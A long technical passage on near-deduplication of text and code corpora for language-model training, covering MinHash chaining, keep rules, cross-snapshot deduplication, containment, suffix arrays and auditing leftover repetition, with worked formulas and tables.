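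LLM360, a project that builds open language models, proposes a different rule in its post *Why legacy bucket unionization breaks LSH MinHash dedup*. The rule keeps as many files as possible without keeping any two that share a bucket. In the example, it keeps versions 1 and 3 and drops only version 2. Finding the best selection is too slow for a large corpus, so LLM360 uses an approximation that starts with the most restrictive buckets.

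LLM360 tested the method on 1.62 billion pages from the web corpus ClueWeb22, where ordinary merging had produced a group of 28.8 million pages. The new rule, combined with repeated searches under different random seeds, reduced the largest group to 1.9 million pages and kept 1,319 million pages instead of 1,255 million. Because the grouping and the searches both changed, the test does not separate their effects. LLM360 left for later work whether training on the extra 64 million pages produces a better model.

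A program can also limit chaining by comparing each file in turn only with the files it has already kept. If the three versions come in the order 1, 2, 3, it keeps versions 1 and 3, but if version 2 comes first, it keeps only version 2.

### Choosing the copy that stays

The simplest rule is to keep whichever member of the group came first in the input. Chopra reports that BigCode's released deduplication script does this. Penedo and colleagues kept a random member instead. Both rules work without any information about the files, but they don't favour the better copy.

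Developers can use a document's length or crawl date to choose which copy to keep. *SomaliWeb v1* describes a rule that keeps the longest document, which protects against truncated copies but may favour pages with more menus and advertising. The developers of the English web corpus in *WanJuan-CC* (2024) processed the newest crawls first so that the latest copy of a page stayed. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an explicit rule that keeps the more recently crawled of two matching pages.

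For code, popularity usually comes first. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the report on an open code model, preferred the copy with the most stars and the latest commit. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a corpus drawn from 224 million GitHub repositories, ranks copies by stars, then forks, then whether the licence is permissive, and then the earliest repository creation date. Stars and an early date both favour an original project over its copies, which also makes it easier to credit the author. According to Chopra, the program behind The Stack v2 put the licence first. If a popular copy has no licence and a less popular one has a permissive licence, version 3 keeps the popular copy and version 2 keeps the licensed one, which affects which source a developer can cite for the code.

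Huang and colleagues also tested filtering by stars. A model trained only on files from repositories with at least five stars did worse than one trained on all files, probably because the filter reduced variety. This is weak evidence against ranking copies by stars, because the filter removes files that have no equivalent elsewhere, while ranking only chooses among files that are nearly the same.

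Tu and colleagues can keep more than one file per group. They rank the files by repository stars, repository creation time and length, and keep the top half, rounding up, so a group of three is reduced to two files and a pair to one. The table compares this rule with the others for two groups of 100 files, one in which every file matches every other and one in which the files form a chain and each matches only its neighbours.

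| Rule | Files left if all 100 match each other | Files left if the 100 form a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact deduplication only | 100 | 100 |
| One per connected component (first, random, newest, longest or most stars) | 1 | 1 |
| Half of each connected component (Tu and colleagues) | 50 | 50 |
| Most files without a shared bucket (LLM360) | 1 | 50 |
| Comparison with kept files only, from one end of the chain to the other | 1 | 50 |

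The half rule leaves more repetition in larger groups. It keeps 500 files from a group of 1,000 near-copies, and would keep 125,467 from a group as large as the largest in C4. Tu and colleagues describe no separate step for exact duplicates, so some of the kept files may be identical.

Their counts also give a minimum for how many files were in groups. The rule removes at most half of any group, so the groups must contain at least twice as many files as it removes. It cut the Python files by 45.5%, from 1.05 billion to 575 million, so at least 91% of them belonged to a group. Huang and colleagues, who kept one file per group, reduced 486 million Python files to 30 million, 6.3% of the original number. The two pipelines also differ in how they clean and match files, but the keep rule probably accounts for much of the gap.

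One argument for keeping several copies is that people may copy good files more often, so those files deserve more weight in training. A developer can set that weight more precisely by keeping one copy and recording the size of its group. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, kept one page per group and then repeated pages in training according to how much duplication it had found. This improved results even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little or not at all.

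For *The Stack v3*, Hugging Face released the full corpus with all its near-duplicates and a group number for each indexed file, so other developers can apply their own rule for which copy to keep without repeating the search for matches.

### Comparing files or whole repositories

A keep rule applies only to files that the program has compared. Some developers compare whole repositories, treating each as one long file. According to Huang and colleagues, the developers of the code model DeepSeek-Coder deduplicated their corpus this way. Comparing whole repositories keeps projects complete, so a model can learn how their files work together.

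Near-deduplicating whole projects leaves many copied files in the corpus. Suppose that two projects have 1,000 shingles each and share only the 400 that come from the same vendored library. Their Jaccard similarity is 400 / 1,600 = 0.25, which is too low to count as a match, so both projects stay, each with its copy of the library.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on the Python files available on GitHub:

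| Unit of comparison | Before | After | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 485,817,123 files | 30,488,834 files | 32.74 billion |
| Repository | 11,037,352 repositories | 7,480,488 repositories | 99.47 billion |

Comparing repositories left three times as many tokens as comparing files, but most of the difference was repetition. When Huang and colleagues then deduplicated the remaining repositories by file, they found another 68 billion tokens to remove, leaving about as many as comparing files from the start. Files with an exact copy elsewhere in the remaining repositories accounted for 52 billion tokens, so simple hashing would have removed much of the surplus.

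A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the file-level version did much better on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python programming tasks, than a model of the same size trained on the other version. Both models were tested during training. This is good evidence for comparing files when the goal is a model that writes single functions. The tasks do not test work across several files, and such work is the main reason to keep repositories complete.

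Developers can partly combine the two approaches by deduplicating files and then arranging the remaining ones by repository, as Hugging Face did for the training version of *The Stack v3*. Related files still appear together in the training data, although some files from each project may be missing.

### Comparing across languages and sources

Tu and colleagues compared only files with the same extension, which is narrower than comparing files in the same programming language. Their list has seven extensions for C++, so they never compared `matrix.cc` with a copy renamed `matrix.cpp`. Hugging Face ignored language when matching files for *The Stack v3*, which catches such copies, as well as copies of header files labeled C in one project and C++ in another. The gain over comparing by extension is probably small.

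Corpora for general models combine code with web pages, books and other sources, and some text appears in more than one source. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), a study of one such corpus, notes that most developers deduplicate each source separately because it is simpler and takes less memory. This leaves any overlap between sources in place. SlimPajama's developers compared all sources with each other, and had to write their own tool because the standard program ran out of memory. They found the most duplication in web pages and GitHub code.

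### Comparing across snapshots of the web

Common Crawl, a public web archive, publishes regular snapshots, and many pages appear in one after another. Penedo and colleagues first tried to remove these repeats from 96 snapshots, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They worked from newest to oldest and removed any page that matched one they had already processed. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained in total.

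A model with 1.71 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens, scored little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus.

Penedo and colleagues then trained two models on text from a single 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that had survived, and the other used the removed text, which they had first deduplicated on its own to 171 billion tokens. The model trained on the removed text was better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

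This is probably because good pages tend to stay online for years. Newer snapshots contain them again, and deduplication keeps only the newest copy, so an old snapshot is left mostly with pages that soon disappeared. The good pages are still in the corpus, but they now appear only once, like the bad ones, so they have less weight in training. The Japanese corpus, whose developers also preferred newer pages, lost old text in the same way. Fewer than 40% of the pages collected before February 2023 survived, and fewer than 20% of those from around 2020.

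When Penedo and colleagues instead deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. They suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that thinning out groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. When they also kept only one page per web address across all these snapshots, 5.6 trillion tokens remained and scores were lower.

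The experiment is weaker evidence about training on the whole corpus. The model was trained on 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, or 1.75%. A page with one copy in each of the 96 snapshots would appear 1.7 times on average in that sample, compared with 96 times in the whole corpus. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that small samples hide repetition, and chose 350 billion tokens partly for this reason.

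*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes splitting the archive into 100 parts, each with a hundredth of every snapshot, and deduplicating each part separately. The developers also kept a list of the web addresses in finished parts and removed those addresses from later ones. RefinedWeb therefore contains few repeated visits to the same address, yet it did as well as the corpus that keeps them. Removing repeats across snapshots does not have to lower scores, although the two corpora also differ in other steps.

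Such a split, like the one into 32 parts in *Olmo 3*, leaves most copies in a small group in place. If 100 copies at different addresses were spread at random over its parts, about 63 would remain.

Removing more data worked better in the code experiment by Huang and colleagues, while removing less worked better in the web experiment. One possible reason is corpus size. The two Python versions had only 33 and 99 billion tokens, so a model could be trained on all of the data, including every copy. The web model was trained on such a small sample that most of the repetition was left out.

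### Comparing versions of the same file

Developers who train on the history of code have to decide whether to compare the versions of a file with each other. Chopra, who works at the software company GitLab, measured the effect of comparing them. The main sample is 306 repositories in eight programming languages, drawn at random from 122,189 that had at least 10 stars, 200 commits and a permissive licence. Chopra also hand-picked 25 mature repositories with long histories. Chopra then ran BigCode's released script on the versions within each of the 306 sampled repositories and 10 of the mature ones.

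The table gives the size of each corpus as a multiple of the repository's current code. All figures are medians.

| | Random sample | Mature repositories |
|---|---|---|
| All versions | 19× | 89× |
| After exact deduplication | about 19× | about 89× |
| After MinHash, threshold 0.9 | 4.4× | 5.8× |
| After MinHash, threshold 0.85 | 3.3× | 3.7× |
| After MinHash, threshold 0.7 | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| After MinHash, threshold 0.7, newest version kept | 2.1× | 2.2× |

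Exact deduplication removes almost nothing, as in the earlier example of `utils.py`. At a threshold of 0.7, MinHash removes 89% of the text in the random sample and 98% in the mature repositories. The remaining text is mostly versions separated by large edits. Chopra's own MinHash implementation left more text in the random sample, about 3.1 times the current code, so the exact figure depends on the implementation.

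The script often kept an outdated version. It kept the current version of only 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in the mature repositories. When Chopra kept the newest member of each group instead, the share rose to 94% in both. The remaining 6% were probably grouped with a more recently changed file, since only one file per group can stay.

Chaining makes the choice of which copy to keep more important. If a file changes gradually over many years, its versions can form a single group even if the first and last have little in common. If the script keeps an early version, most of the file's current code is missing from the corpus.

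The figures of 40% and 52% depend on the order of the input. The script keeps the first member of each group, and Chopra supplied the versions sorted by hash, so the choice is effectively random with respect to time. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest gives the better result with the same script, but leaves a little more text. The reverse order would probably give a worse result than Chopra's.

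Chopra did not train any models, so the study does not show that keeping the newest version improves them. The argument for keeping it is that older versions may lack bug fixes and are less likely to use current programming interfaces. Chopra cites a study by Jahanshahi and Mockus, who found that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 had a newer version in their repository, and that about one in six of these newer versions fixed a bug. But the newest versions also contain any fixes that later became benchmark answers, which a developer has to remove separately.

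The results apply to corpora that treat each version as a complete file. Training a model on how programmers edit code requires the intermediate versions, and Chopra recommends keeping all of them for that purpose. The study also leaves out copies shared between repositories. Its mature set for deduplication omits four of the largest histories, including the web framework Django's, because they were too large to process.

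## Why repeated lines and blocks survive file-level deduplication

A keep rule can remove a file only if it matches another file, and two files that share only a function or a licence notice almost never match. In the five-file example, A and D both contain the function `mean`. With five-token shingles, A has 25 shingles, D has 26, and they share seven, so their Jaccard similarity is 7 / 44 = 0.16. This is below any commonly used threshold, so both files stay in the corpus. A and E share the line `import math` but no run of five tokens, so their similarity is 0. Using more hashes would not help, because it would only bring the MinHash estimates closer to these low values.

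### How much two files must share to match

Suppose that two files have L distinct shingles each and share a fraction f of them. They have fL shingles in common and 2L − fL between them, so

J = fL / (2L − fL) = f / (2 − f)

Solving for f gives the fraction they must share to reach a threshold t:

f = 2t / (1 + t)

At a threshold of 0.7, two equally long files match only if they share at least 82% of their shingles, and at 0.85 the minimum rises to 92%. Even a perfect search at 0.7 can therefore leave two files that share four fifths of their content.

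*Mash*, a paper on a tool that compares genomes with MinHash, uses the same formula. The formula also works for files of different lengths if f is the number of shared shingles divided by the average number of shingles in the two files.

A difference in length further limits the similarity between two files. They cannot share more shingles than the shorter file has, and together they have at least as many as the longer one. Their similarity is therefore at most the shorter file's shingle count divided by the longer file's. At a threshold of 0.7, a file cannot match one with more than 1.43 times as many shingles, even if the longer file contains all of the shorter file's text.

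Banding makes the requirement stricter in practice. With the 17 bands of 15 hashes that Tu and colleagues used, two equally long files must share about 89% of their shingles to have a 50% chance of matching in at least one band. The figure rises to about 94% for Python and JavaScript, where files must match in at least three bands.

### Three worked cases

**A shared licence notice.** Two source files of 1,000 tokens each begin with the same 170-token notice, about the length of the full MIT licence, and have nothing else in common. Each file has 996 five-token shingles, and 166 of them come from the notice:

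J = 166 / (996 + 996 − 166) = 0.09

With 17 bands of 15, the chance that the two files share a band is about 4 in 10¹⁵. A million files with this notice form 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the expected number of matches is 0.002. All million copies of the notice, or 170 million tokens, would almost certainly stay in the corpus.

Developers therefore need a separate step for licence notices. Tu and colleagues rewrite these notices during cleaning, but their cleaning profile for web scripts omits this step, so the notices in JavaScript files presumably remain.

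If a programmer copies a module and replaces half of it, the two files have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3. With 17 bands of 15 hashes each, only about one such pair in 840,000 becomes a candidate, so the program almost never compares the two files.

A short file can have a low similarity to a long file that contains all of it. If the short file has 100 shingles and the long one has those and 900 others, their similarity is only 0.1, although the short file's containment is 1. This happens when a build tool joins many source files into one. The low score is useful for some purposes. *Mash* measures similarity so that a virus and a bacterial genome containing its DNA do not count as identical. A developer who wants to know whether the short file adds anything to the corpus needs containment instead.

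A file can also consist entirely of text found in other files and still match none of them. If it takes a fifth of its shingles from each of five other files of the same length, its similarity to each is 0.2 / 1.8 = 0.11.

### Scattered edits

File-level deduplication can also miss near-copies whose differences are spread out. Changing 40 isolated tokens in a file with about 1,000 five-token shingles lowers the similarity to (1,000 − 5 × 40) / (1,000 + 5 × 40) = 0.67, by the earlier formula. The copy then falls below a threshold of 0.7, although 96% of its tokens are unchanged.

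If the 40 changed tokens are next to each other, they alter only 44 shingles, and the similarity is 0.92, so the position of the edits can matter more than their number. When a programmer renames a variable that occurs in 40 places, the edits are scattered and the copy stays in the corpus. Replacing one 40-token function with a different one adds more new code, but that copy still counts as a near-duplicate.

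*Skmer*, which describes another tool for comparing genomes, gives the formula for changes at random positions. If each token changes with probability d, a shingle of n tokens survives with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, which is also the expected shared fraction f. Setting this equal to 2t / (1 + t) gives the share of tokens that has to change before a copy drops to the threshold:

d = 1 − (2t / (1 + t))^(1/n)

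| Threshold | Shared fraction needed | Random changes tolerated, 5-token shingles | Random changes tolerated, 13-token shingles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 7.8% of tokens | 3.1% of tokens |
| 0.7 | 82% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 89% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.85 | 92% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Randomly placed word changes lower the similarity between two copies slightly less than widely spaced ones, because some fall close together and alter the same shingles. Deduplicating a web corpus with 13-token shingles and a similarity threshold of 0.8 can still leave copies in which fewer than one word in a hundred differs.

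The threshold affects how many versions of an edited file survive MinHash deduplication. In ten mature repositories, the median source file had 44 versions. When Chopra ran a separately written MinHash program on these versions, a median of two per file survived at a threshold of 0.7, and seven or eight at 0.9.

### Other ways repetition escapes

Shingle sets also hide repetition within a file. If a function has 100 distinct shingles, a file that contains it five times in a row has only four more distinct shingles, from the joins between copies. Its similarity to a file with one copy is 100 / 104 = 0.96. If the program keeps the longer file, all five copies stay.

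Broder also described a variant that numbers repeated shingles, so that the second occurrence of a shingle counts as a separate element. This would reflect the difference between the two files more accurately, lowering their similarity to 0.19. But it would not remove the extra copies either, and the lower similarity would make the program more likely to keep both files. Broder found the sets without numbering faster in practice.

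Very short files may never enter the comparison. Tu and colleagues compute signatures only for files with at least five tokens, and keep every file for which they find no match. Every copy of a four-token file that passes their other filters therefore stays in the corpus. Each of these files holds little text, so this matters mainly when there are very many of them.

Some copies also survive when a corpus is divided into parts and files are compared only within each part. Tu and colleagues compare only files with the same extension, so their program never compares a Python script with a Markdown tutorial that consists mostly of the same script.

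Banding misses some pairs whose similarity is above the threshold. *Wieszcz-XIX* uses 64 hashes in 8 bands of 8 and calculates that its search would miss 23% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8 and 1% at 0.9.

A keep rule may retain several matched files by design, as the rule that keeps half of each group does. Even if a rule keeps only one file per group, that file can still share blocks with files in other groups. Chopra found such repetition in a corpus that had already been near-deduplicated.

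### What the obvious repairs cost

A developer could lower the similarity threshold, search by containment, or compare units smaller than files. The table shows which kinds of repetition each change would find if banding missed nothing. The windows in the table are overlapping stretches of 100 tokens.

| Repetition | Files, threshold 0.3 | Files, containment of at least 0.8 | Functions, threshold 0.7 | Windows, threshold 0.7 |
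|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170-token licence notice | No | No | No | Yes |
| Half the content of two equally long files | Yes | No | If it consists of whole functions | If it is in long blocks |
| Short file inside one ten times as long | No | Yes | If it contains functions | Yes |
| Copy with 4% of tokens changed at even intervals | Yes | Just | Some functions | A few windows |
| Long function repeated within one file | No | No | Yes | Yes |

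#### Lowering the threshold

A moderately lower threshold finds more near-copies. According to Chopra, BigCode removed a further 16–20% of files when it lowered the threshold to 0.7, though it also switched to five-token shingles, which may explain part of this.

A threshold low enough to catch shared blocks would have to be much lower, and would also delete a lot of unique text. A threshold of 1/3 would match two files that share half their content, and removing one would delete as much new code as repeated code. A threshold of 0.09 would match the files with the licence notice. A million of them would form one group, and keeping only one file would delete about 830 million tokens of other code along with 170 million tokens of notices. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) raises the same objection, that lower thresholds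 can remove documents that share only a limited passage and are otherwise unique.

Low thresholds also make chaining worse. At a threshold of 0.5, a whole file can match both its first half and its second half, even if the halves have nothing in common, so all three go into one group.

#### Searching by containment

Containment is the right measure for a short file inside a long one, because removing the short file usually loses almost nothing if all its shingles recur in the long one. *Asymmetric Minwise Hashing* (2014) similarly argues for containment in search, where longer records get lower Jaccard similarity scores even if they contain every word of the query.

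The difficulty is finding the pairs, because banding responds to Jaccard similarity. *LSH Ensemble* (2016) describes a way to convert one measure into the other. If the short file has q shingles and the long file has x, a containment of c corresponds to

J = c / (x/q + 1 − c)

For a containment of 0.8, the Jaccard similarity is 0.67 if the files are equally long and 0.08 if one is ten times as long as the other. No single Jaccard threshold suits both cases, so LSH Ensemble partitions files by size and calculates a threshold for each partition from the largest size in it. No true match falls below this threshold, although banding can still miss some.

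The method also admits weaker matches. Suppose a partition holds files with 500 to 1,000 shingles, and the program searches it for a file with 100. The program uses the largest size, 1,000, to convert a containment of 0.8 into a similarity threshold of 0.08. A file with only 500 shingles reaches that threshold at a containment of 0.44, so the program has to check the candidates afterwards.

The number of candidates can also become a problem. With 128 hashes in bands of two, only about a third of pairs with a similarity of 0.08 would match. Bands of one would catch nearly all of them, but also 72% of pairs with a similarity of 0.01, which two unrelated source files can reach by sharing a few common phrases.

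*INFUSER* (2026), which presents a method for improving the reasoning of language models, also describes a check for whether fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 contained passages from the developers' own, much longer documents. The developers ran LSH Ensemble with 128 hashes, 32 partitions and a containment threshold of 0.8, alongside an ordinary Jaccard search, and concluded that there was no leak. Estimates from MinHash signatures are imprecise when texts differ so much in length. With 128 hashes and one text ten times as long as the other, an estimated containment of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.2.

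Broder proposed a different kind of sample for estimating containment. It keeps every shingle whose hash is divisible by a chosen number m. The sample grows with the file, so longer files take more storage. A larger m saves space but, as Broder acknowledged, leaves too few shingles from a short file for a reliable estimate. With m = 64, a file with 100 shingles keeps only one or two on average.

For the containment test, *Wieszcz-XIX* calculated what share of each test document's five-word shingles occurred anywhere in the training portion, instead of comparing pairs of documents. In the first round, 51 of the 2,944 test documents had a containment of at least 0.9. Some were newspaper issues catalogued twice, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just below the threshold of 0.8. *Wieszcz-XIX* moved every document with a containment of at least 0.5 into the training portion and repeated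 the test. After three rounds, the highest remaining containment was 0.495.

This test can also detect a file assembled from pieces of several others, which comparisons between pairs miss. It is practical for a 1% sample of the documents, but applying it to a whole corpus would require an index of every shingle. For 6.6 billion files with 1,000 distinct shingles each, the hashes alone could take up 53 terabytes.

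Containment does not solve the problem of shared blocks. Two equally long files that share half their content have a containment of 0.5, and the files with the licence notice have a containment of 0.17. Matching them would require a low threshold, and removing the matched files would again delete the unique text around the shared part. Containment works better for finding a known short text, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using it to find evaluation text inside longer documents.

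#### Comparing functions

If each function is a separate unit, two copies of `mean` match regardless of the files around them. Karaman and Akarsu (2025), in *Code2Doc*, used this approach to build a dataset of functions paired with their documentation. They worked in four steps:

1. They extracted 52,069 functions from more than 30 repositories with Tree-sitter, a program that identifies the parts of source code.
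2. They filtered out functions that were trivial or poorly documented.
3. They removed comments and extra white space, hashed the remaining code, and dropped exact duplicates.
4. They ran MinHash on the functions that were left and discarded each one that matched a function they had already kept.

The finished dataset has 13,358 functions, about a quarter of the original number. The quality filters removed an unknown share of the rest, so these totals do not show how common duplicate functions were.

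Shingle length is harder to choose for short functions. With five-token shingles, `mean` has only six shingles, and renaming `total` to `subtotal` changes all of them, so the similarity falls to 0. Karaman and Akarsu used sets of single tokens, which would give a similarity of 0.75. But single tokens produce more false matches because they ignore token order.

A function-level search also needs a parser for each language and leaves out everything that is not a function, including licence notices, imports and configuration files. Removal is a bigger problem in a corpus of whole files, because deleting a repeated function leaves behind calls to it. *Code2Doc* does not have this problem because each function is a separate training example. A developer working with whole files can avoid it by using the matches only to find files made up mostly of repeated functions, and removing those files whole.

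#### Comparing fixed windows

Splitting files into windows doesn't require a parser. The program cuts each file into windows of, for example, 100 tokens and treats each window as a small file, so the formula for the shared fraction applies to windows too. At a threshold of 0.7, two windows match if they share a run of at least 84 tokens, so the search still misses most short functions.

To match, two windows must also start within 16 tokens of each other in the copied text. If each window begins where the last one ends, a copied block may start near the beginning of a window in one file and in the middle of a window in another. With random positions, the windows are close enough to match about a third of the time. Starting a new window every 32 tokens solves the problem for long blocks, because some pair of windows will always be close enough.

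This overlap increases the storage needed. A file with 1,000 tokens would have 29 windows, each with its own signature. If Tu and colleagues' files averaged 1,000 tokens, storing full signatures would take about 390 terabytes instead of 13.5. The program would also have to cut text out of files after finding the matches, and a window can begin or end in the middle of a statement.

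## Measuring the repetition that is left

A developer can estimate how much repeated text remains in a corpus by auditing a random sample. This takes far less computation than matching every function or window, and it shows whether a further cleaning step is worth building. The audit has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of files, separately for each programming language.
2. Count how often each line of the sample occurs in the whole corpus.
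3. Do the same for windows of several consecutive lines.
4. Find long passages that recur verbatim, using a suffix array.
5. Read the passages that account for the most repeated text.

The auditor has to compare the sample with the whole corpus, because a small sample rarely contains both copies of a passage. If a passage has c copies in different files and the sample holds a share p of all files, a sampled copy has a partner in the sample with probability

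1 − (1 − p)^(c − 1)

If a passage in a 1% sample has two copies in the full collection, the chance that the other copy is also in the sample is 1%. If it has 100 copies, the chance that at least one other is in the sample is 63%. *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (Gabel and Su, 2010) found the same effect of sample size when it compared one game's code with larger and larger parts of its collection, from about 1,000 files to 600,000. The share of the game's code that had a match kept rising, though more slowly towards the end.

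Gabel and Su loaded the token sequences of the project they were studying into memory, then read through the collection once and marked every match. The comparison therefore needs no index of the whole corpus, and its memory use depends on the size of the sample.

They also needed only about 1,500 randomly chosen tokens per project for a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Estimating a share near 5% to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 tokens at the same confidence level. An auditor who samples whole files needs more tokens, since neighbouring tokens tend to be repeated together.

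### Counting lines and windows

Near-deduplication would keep all four of the invented JavaScript files below. The two most similar, `volume.js` and `slider.js`, have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.35 with five-token shingles, if each punctuation mark and each quoted string counts as one token.

```
=== volume.js ===
const fs = require("fs");

function clamp(x, low, high) {
  if (x < low) {
    return low;
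  }
  if (x > high) {
    return high;
  }
  return x;
}

function saveVolume(level) {
  fs.writeFileSync("volume.txt", String(clamp(level, 0, 100)));
}

=== slider.js ===
<the function clamp, as in volume.js>

function moveSlider(slider, step) {
  slider.value = clamp(slider.value + step, slider.min, slider.max);
}

=== print.js ===
const fs = require("fs");

function printFile(path) {
  const lines = fs.readFileSync(path, "utf8").split("\n");
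  for (let i = 0; i < lines.length; i++) {
    console.log(lines[i]);
  }
}

=== count.js ===
function countWords(lines) {
  let count = 0;
  for (let i = 0; i < lines.length; i++) {
    count += lines[i].split(" ").length;
  }
  return count;
}
```

To find repeated lines, a program strips the whitespace at both ends of each line, skips blank lines, hashes the rest and counts the hashes. Of the 39 lines here, 28 (72%) occur more than once. These are 12 closing braces, 12 other lines from the two copies of `clamp`, two imports and two loop headers.

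The repeated braces and imports are not evidence of copying. Without them, 14 repeated lines remain, or 36% of the total. An auditor should filter out uninformative lines by their form, for example by skipping import statements and lines of one or two tokens. Skipping the most frequent lines would be a mistake, because they include lines from common licence notices.

Comparing windows of four consecutive lines removes most of this noise without a list of exceptions. The files contain 27 such windows, and 12 have a copy, all inside `clamp`. Together these 12 cover 18 lines, or 46% of the total. The imports and loop headers are no longer counted because the lines around them differ, and a brace counts only when it is part of a repeated block.

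A fixed four-line window misses any repeated block of three lines, and an edit to one line stops every window that contains it from matching. Trying another window size requires reading the corpus again.

### Finding long repeats with a suffix array

A suffix array finds verbatim repeats of every length at once. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with the word "banana", whose suffix array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3:

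| Starting position | Suffix | Opening letters shared with the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | – |
| 4 | ana | 1 |
| 2 | anana | 3 |
| 1 | banana | 0 |
| 5 | na | 0 |
| 3 | nana | 2 |

The search for repeats takes four steps:

1. The program sorts the suffixes. It stores only their starting positions, since it can look up the letters in the original text.
2. It compares each suffix with the one above it and counts the opening letters they share.
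3. Wherever the count reaches the chosen minimum, it marks the repeated letters at both positions. With a minimum of three, it finds "ana" at positions 4 and 2.
4. It merges marked stretches that overlap. Here, letters 2 to 4 and 4 to 6 become a single stretch from 2 to 6.

Comparing neighbours is enough because sorting puts the suffixes with the longest shared openings next to each other. For a corpus, the program joins all files into one text and works with tokens or bytes instead of letters. A different marker after each file prevents matches from crossing file boundaries.

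Ordinary sorting would be slow because two suffixes from copied passages can agree for thousands of tokens before they differ. Specialised algorithms build the array in time proportional to the length of the text. Lee and colleagues ran one of these on separate parts of the corpus in parallel, then merged the results. Merging also takes longer when matches are long, so it helps to remove copied files first.

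Memory is the main constraint. The array takes 8 bytes per token, which came to 1.5 terabytes for C4. Lee and colleagues could keep the array on disk, but the 350 gigabytes of text had to fit in memory. On a machine with 96 cores and 768 gigabytes of memory, building the array took just under 12 hours, and finding the repeats took less than another hour. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes using machines with up to 2 tebibytes of memory for this step.

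Developers can split a larger corpus into parts, such as the 56 in *Olmo 3*, but they then miss repeats between parts, as they do when they split a corpus for MinHash. To avoid this in an audit, they can build one suffix array for each part together with the sample, and record the longest match found for each sampled position.

### How the minimum length changes the result

The invented files contain 243 tokens. The share that lies in verbatim repeats depends on the shortest repeat that counts:

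| Minimum length | Repeats found | Tokens covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | `clamp`, the loop header and the import | 127 (52%) |
| 10 tokens | `clamp` and the loop header | 110 (45%) |
| 20 tokens | `clamp` | 74 (30%) |
| 50 tokens | None | 0 |

The same corpus therefore counts as half repeated or not repeated at all, depending on the minimum match length. An auditor should report the repeated share across all minimum lengths, which takes no extra searching because the array already gives the longest match at every position.

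These shares include both copies of each passage. If one copy of `clamp` stays in the corpus, only half of the 30%, or about 15%, is surplus. A report should state whether it counts all copies or only the surplus ones.

Lee and colleagues chose a minimum of 50 tokens for web text and news. They found that matches shorter than about 10 tokens were very common. When they read matches of 25 tokens, they found none that looked accidental, and they doubled that length to be safe. The resulting minimum misses `clamp`, although a nine-line function is a plausible thing for a programmer to copy. (Their tokens are fragments of words, so 50 of them may hold less code than 50 tokens in the example.)

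### How repetitive code is without copied files

Lowering the minimum match length finds more copied functions but also more code that programmers wrote independently. Gabel and Su measured how common short repeats are in about 6,000 open-source projects, which contain 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java. For each project, they calculated the share of tokens in runs of a given length that had a match in the collection.

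To try to exclude deliberate copying and compulsory code, they ignored the imports at the top of each file and all C and C++ header files, and did not count matches between identical files or files with the same name. In a second test, they replaced variable and function names consistently, so that code differing only in those names would match. The table gives the median project's share in each test.

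| Length of run | C, exact / renamed | C++, exact / renamed | Java, exact / renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 63.3% / 98.3% | 54.5% / 97.9% | 69.5% / 98.2% |
| 20 tokens | 7.8% / 59.5% | 3.2% / 48.1% | 9.6% / 72.2% |
| 35 tokens | 4.1% / 14.8% | 0.9% / 9.8% | 3.9% / 23.0% |
| 77 tokens | 2.0% / 4.5% | 0.1% / 1.6% | 1.8% / 4.9% |
| 120 tokens | 1.4% / 2.7% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 1.3% / 2.6% |

Six tokens are about one line of code. Even without copied files, more than half of the code in a typical project repeats at that length, so a high count of repeated lines does not mean that deduplication has failed. The 17-token loop header in the example is also short enough to repeat by coincidence.

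At 35 tokens, or five to six lines, exact repeats cover at most about 4% of the typical project. Gabel and Su think these long matches are mostly intentional copies, so a minimum of around 35 tokens is a reasonable starting point for code. A minimum of 20 would include more coincidental matches. The renamed figures are harder to interpret, because a 20-token match may be a disguised copy or a common way of writing a loop.

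Long repeats can also come from code generators, so the last step of the audit is to read them. In one text editor that Gabel and Su examined, the share stayed unusually high even for long runs. More than half of the editor's code was generated files for syntax highlighting. Chopra similarly found that the largest group of near-duplicate files in the random sample consisted of machine-generated classes, which the study had automatically labeled as ordinary source code.

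### Published measurements

Few studies measure repeated passages, and their percentages count different things:

| Source | Text | Shortest repeat counted | Where the copies could be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra | Code, after deduplication | 128 bytes | Other files in the same repository | 4.5% of source code in the median repository |
| *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, as cited by Chopra | Web, after MinHash | 50 tokens | The same hundredth of the corpus | 18% of the remaining text |
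| Lee and colleagues | Web (C4), before MinHash | 50 tokens | The whole corpus | 7.18% of tokens |
| Gabel and Su | Code, with copied files excluded | 35 tokens | The whole collection | 0.9–4.1% of tokens in the median project |

The choice between bytes and tokens probably matters least. In a separate test on code changes, Chopra calculated the share of new text in both units, and the results typically differed by 0.2 percentage points. The minimum length and the set of files searched have much larger effects.

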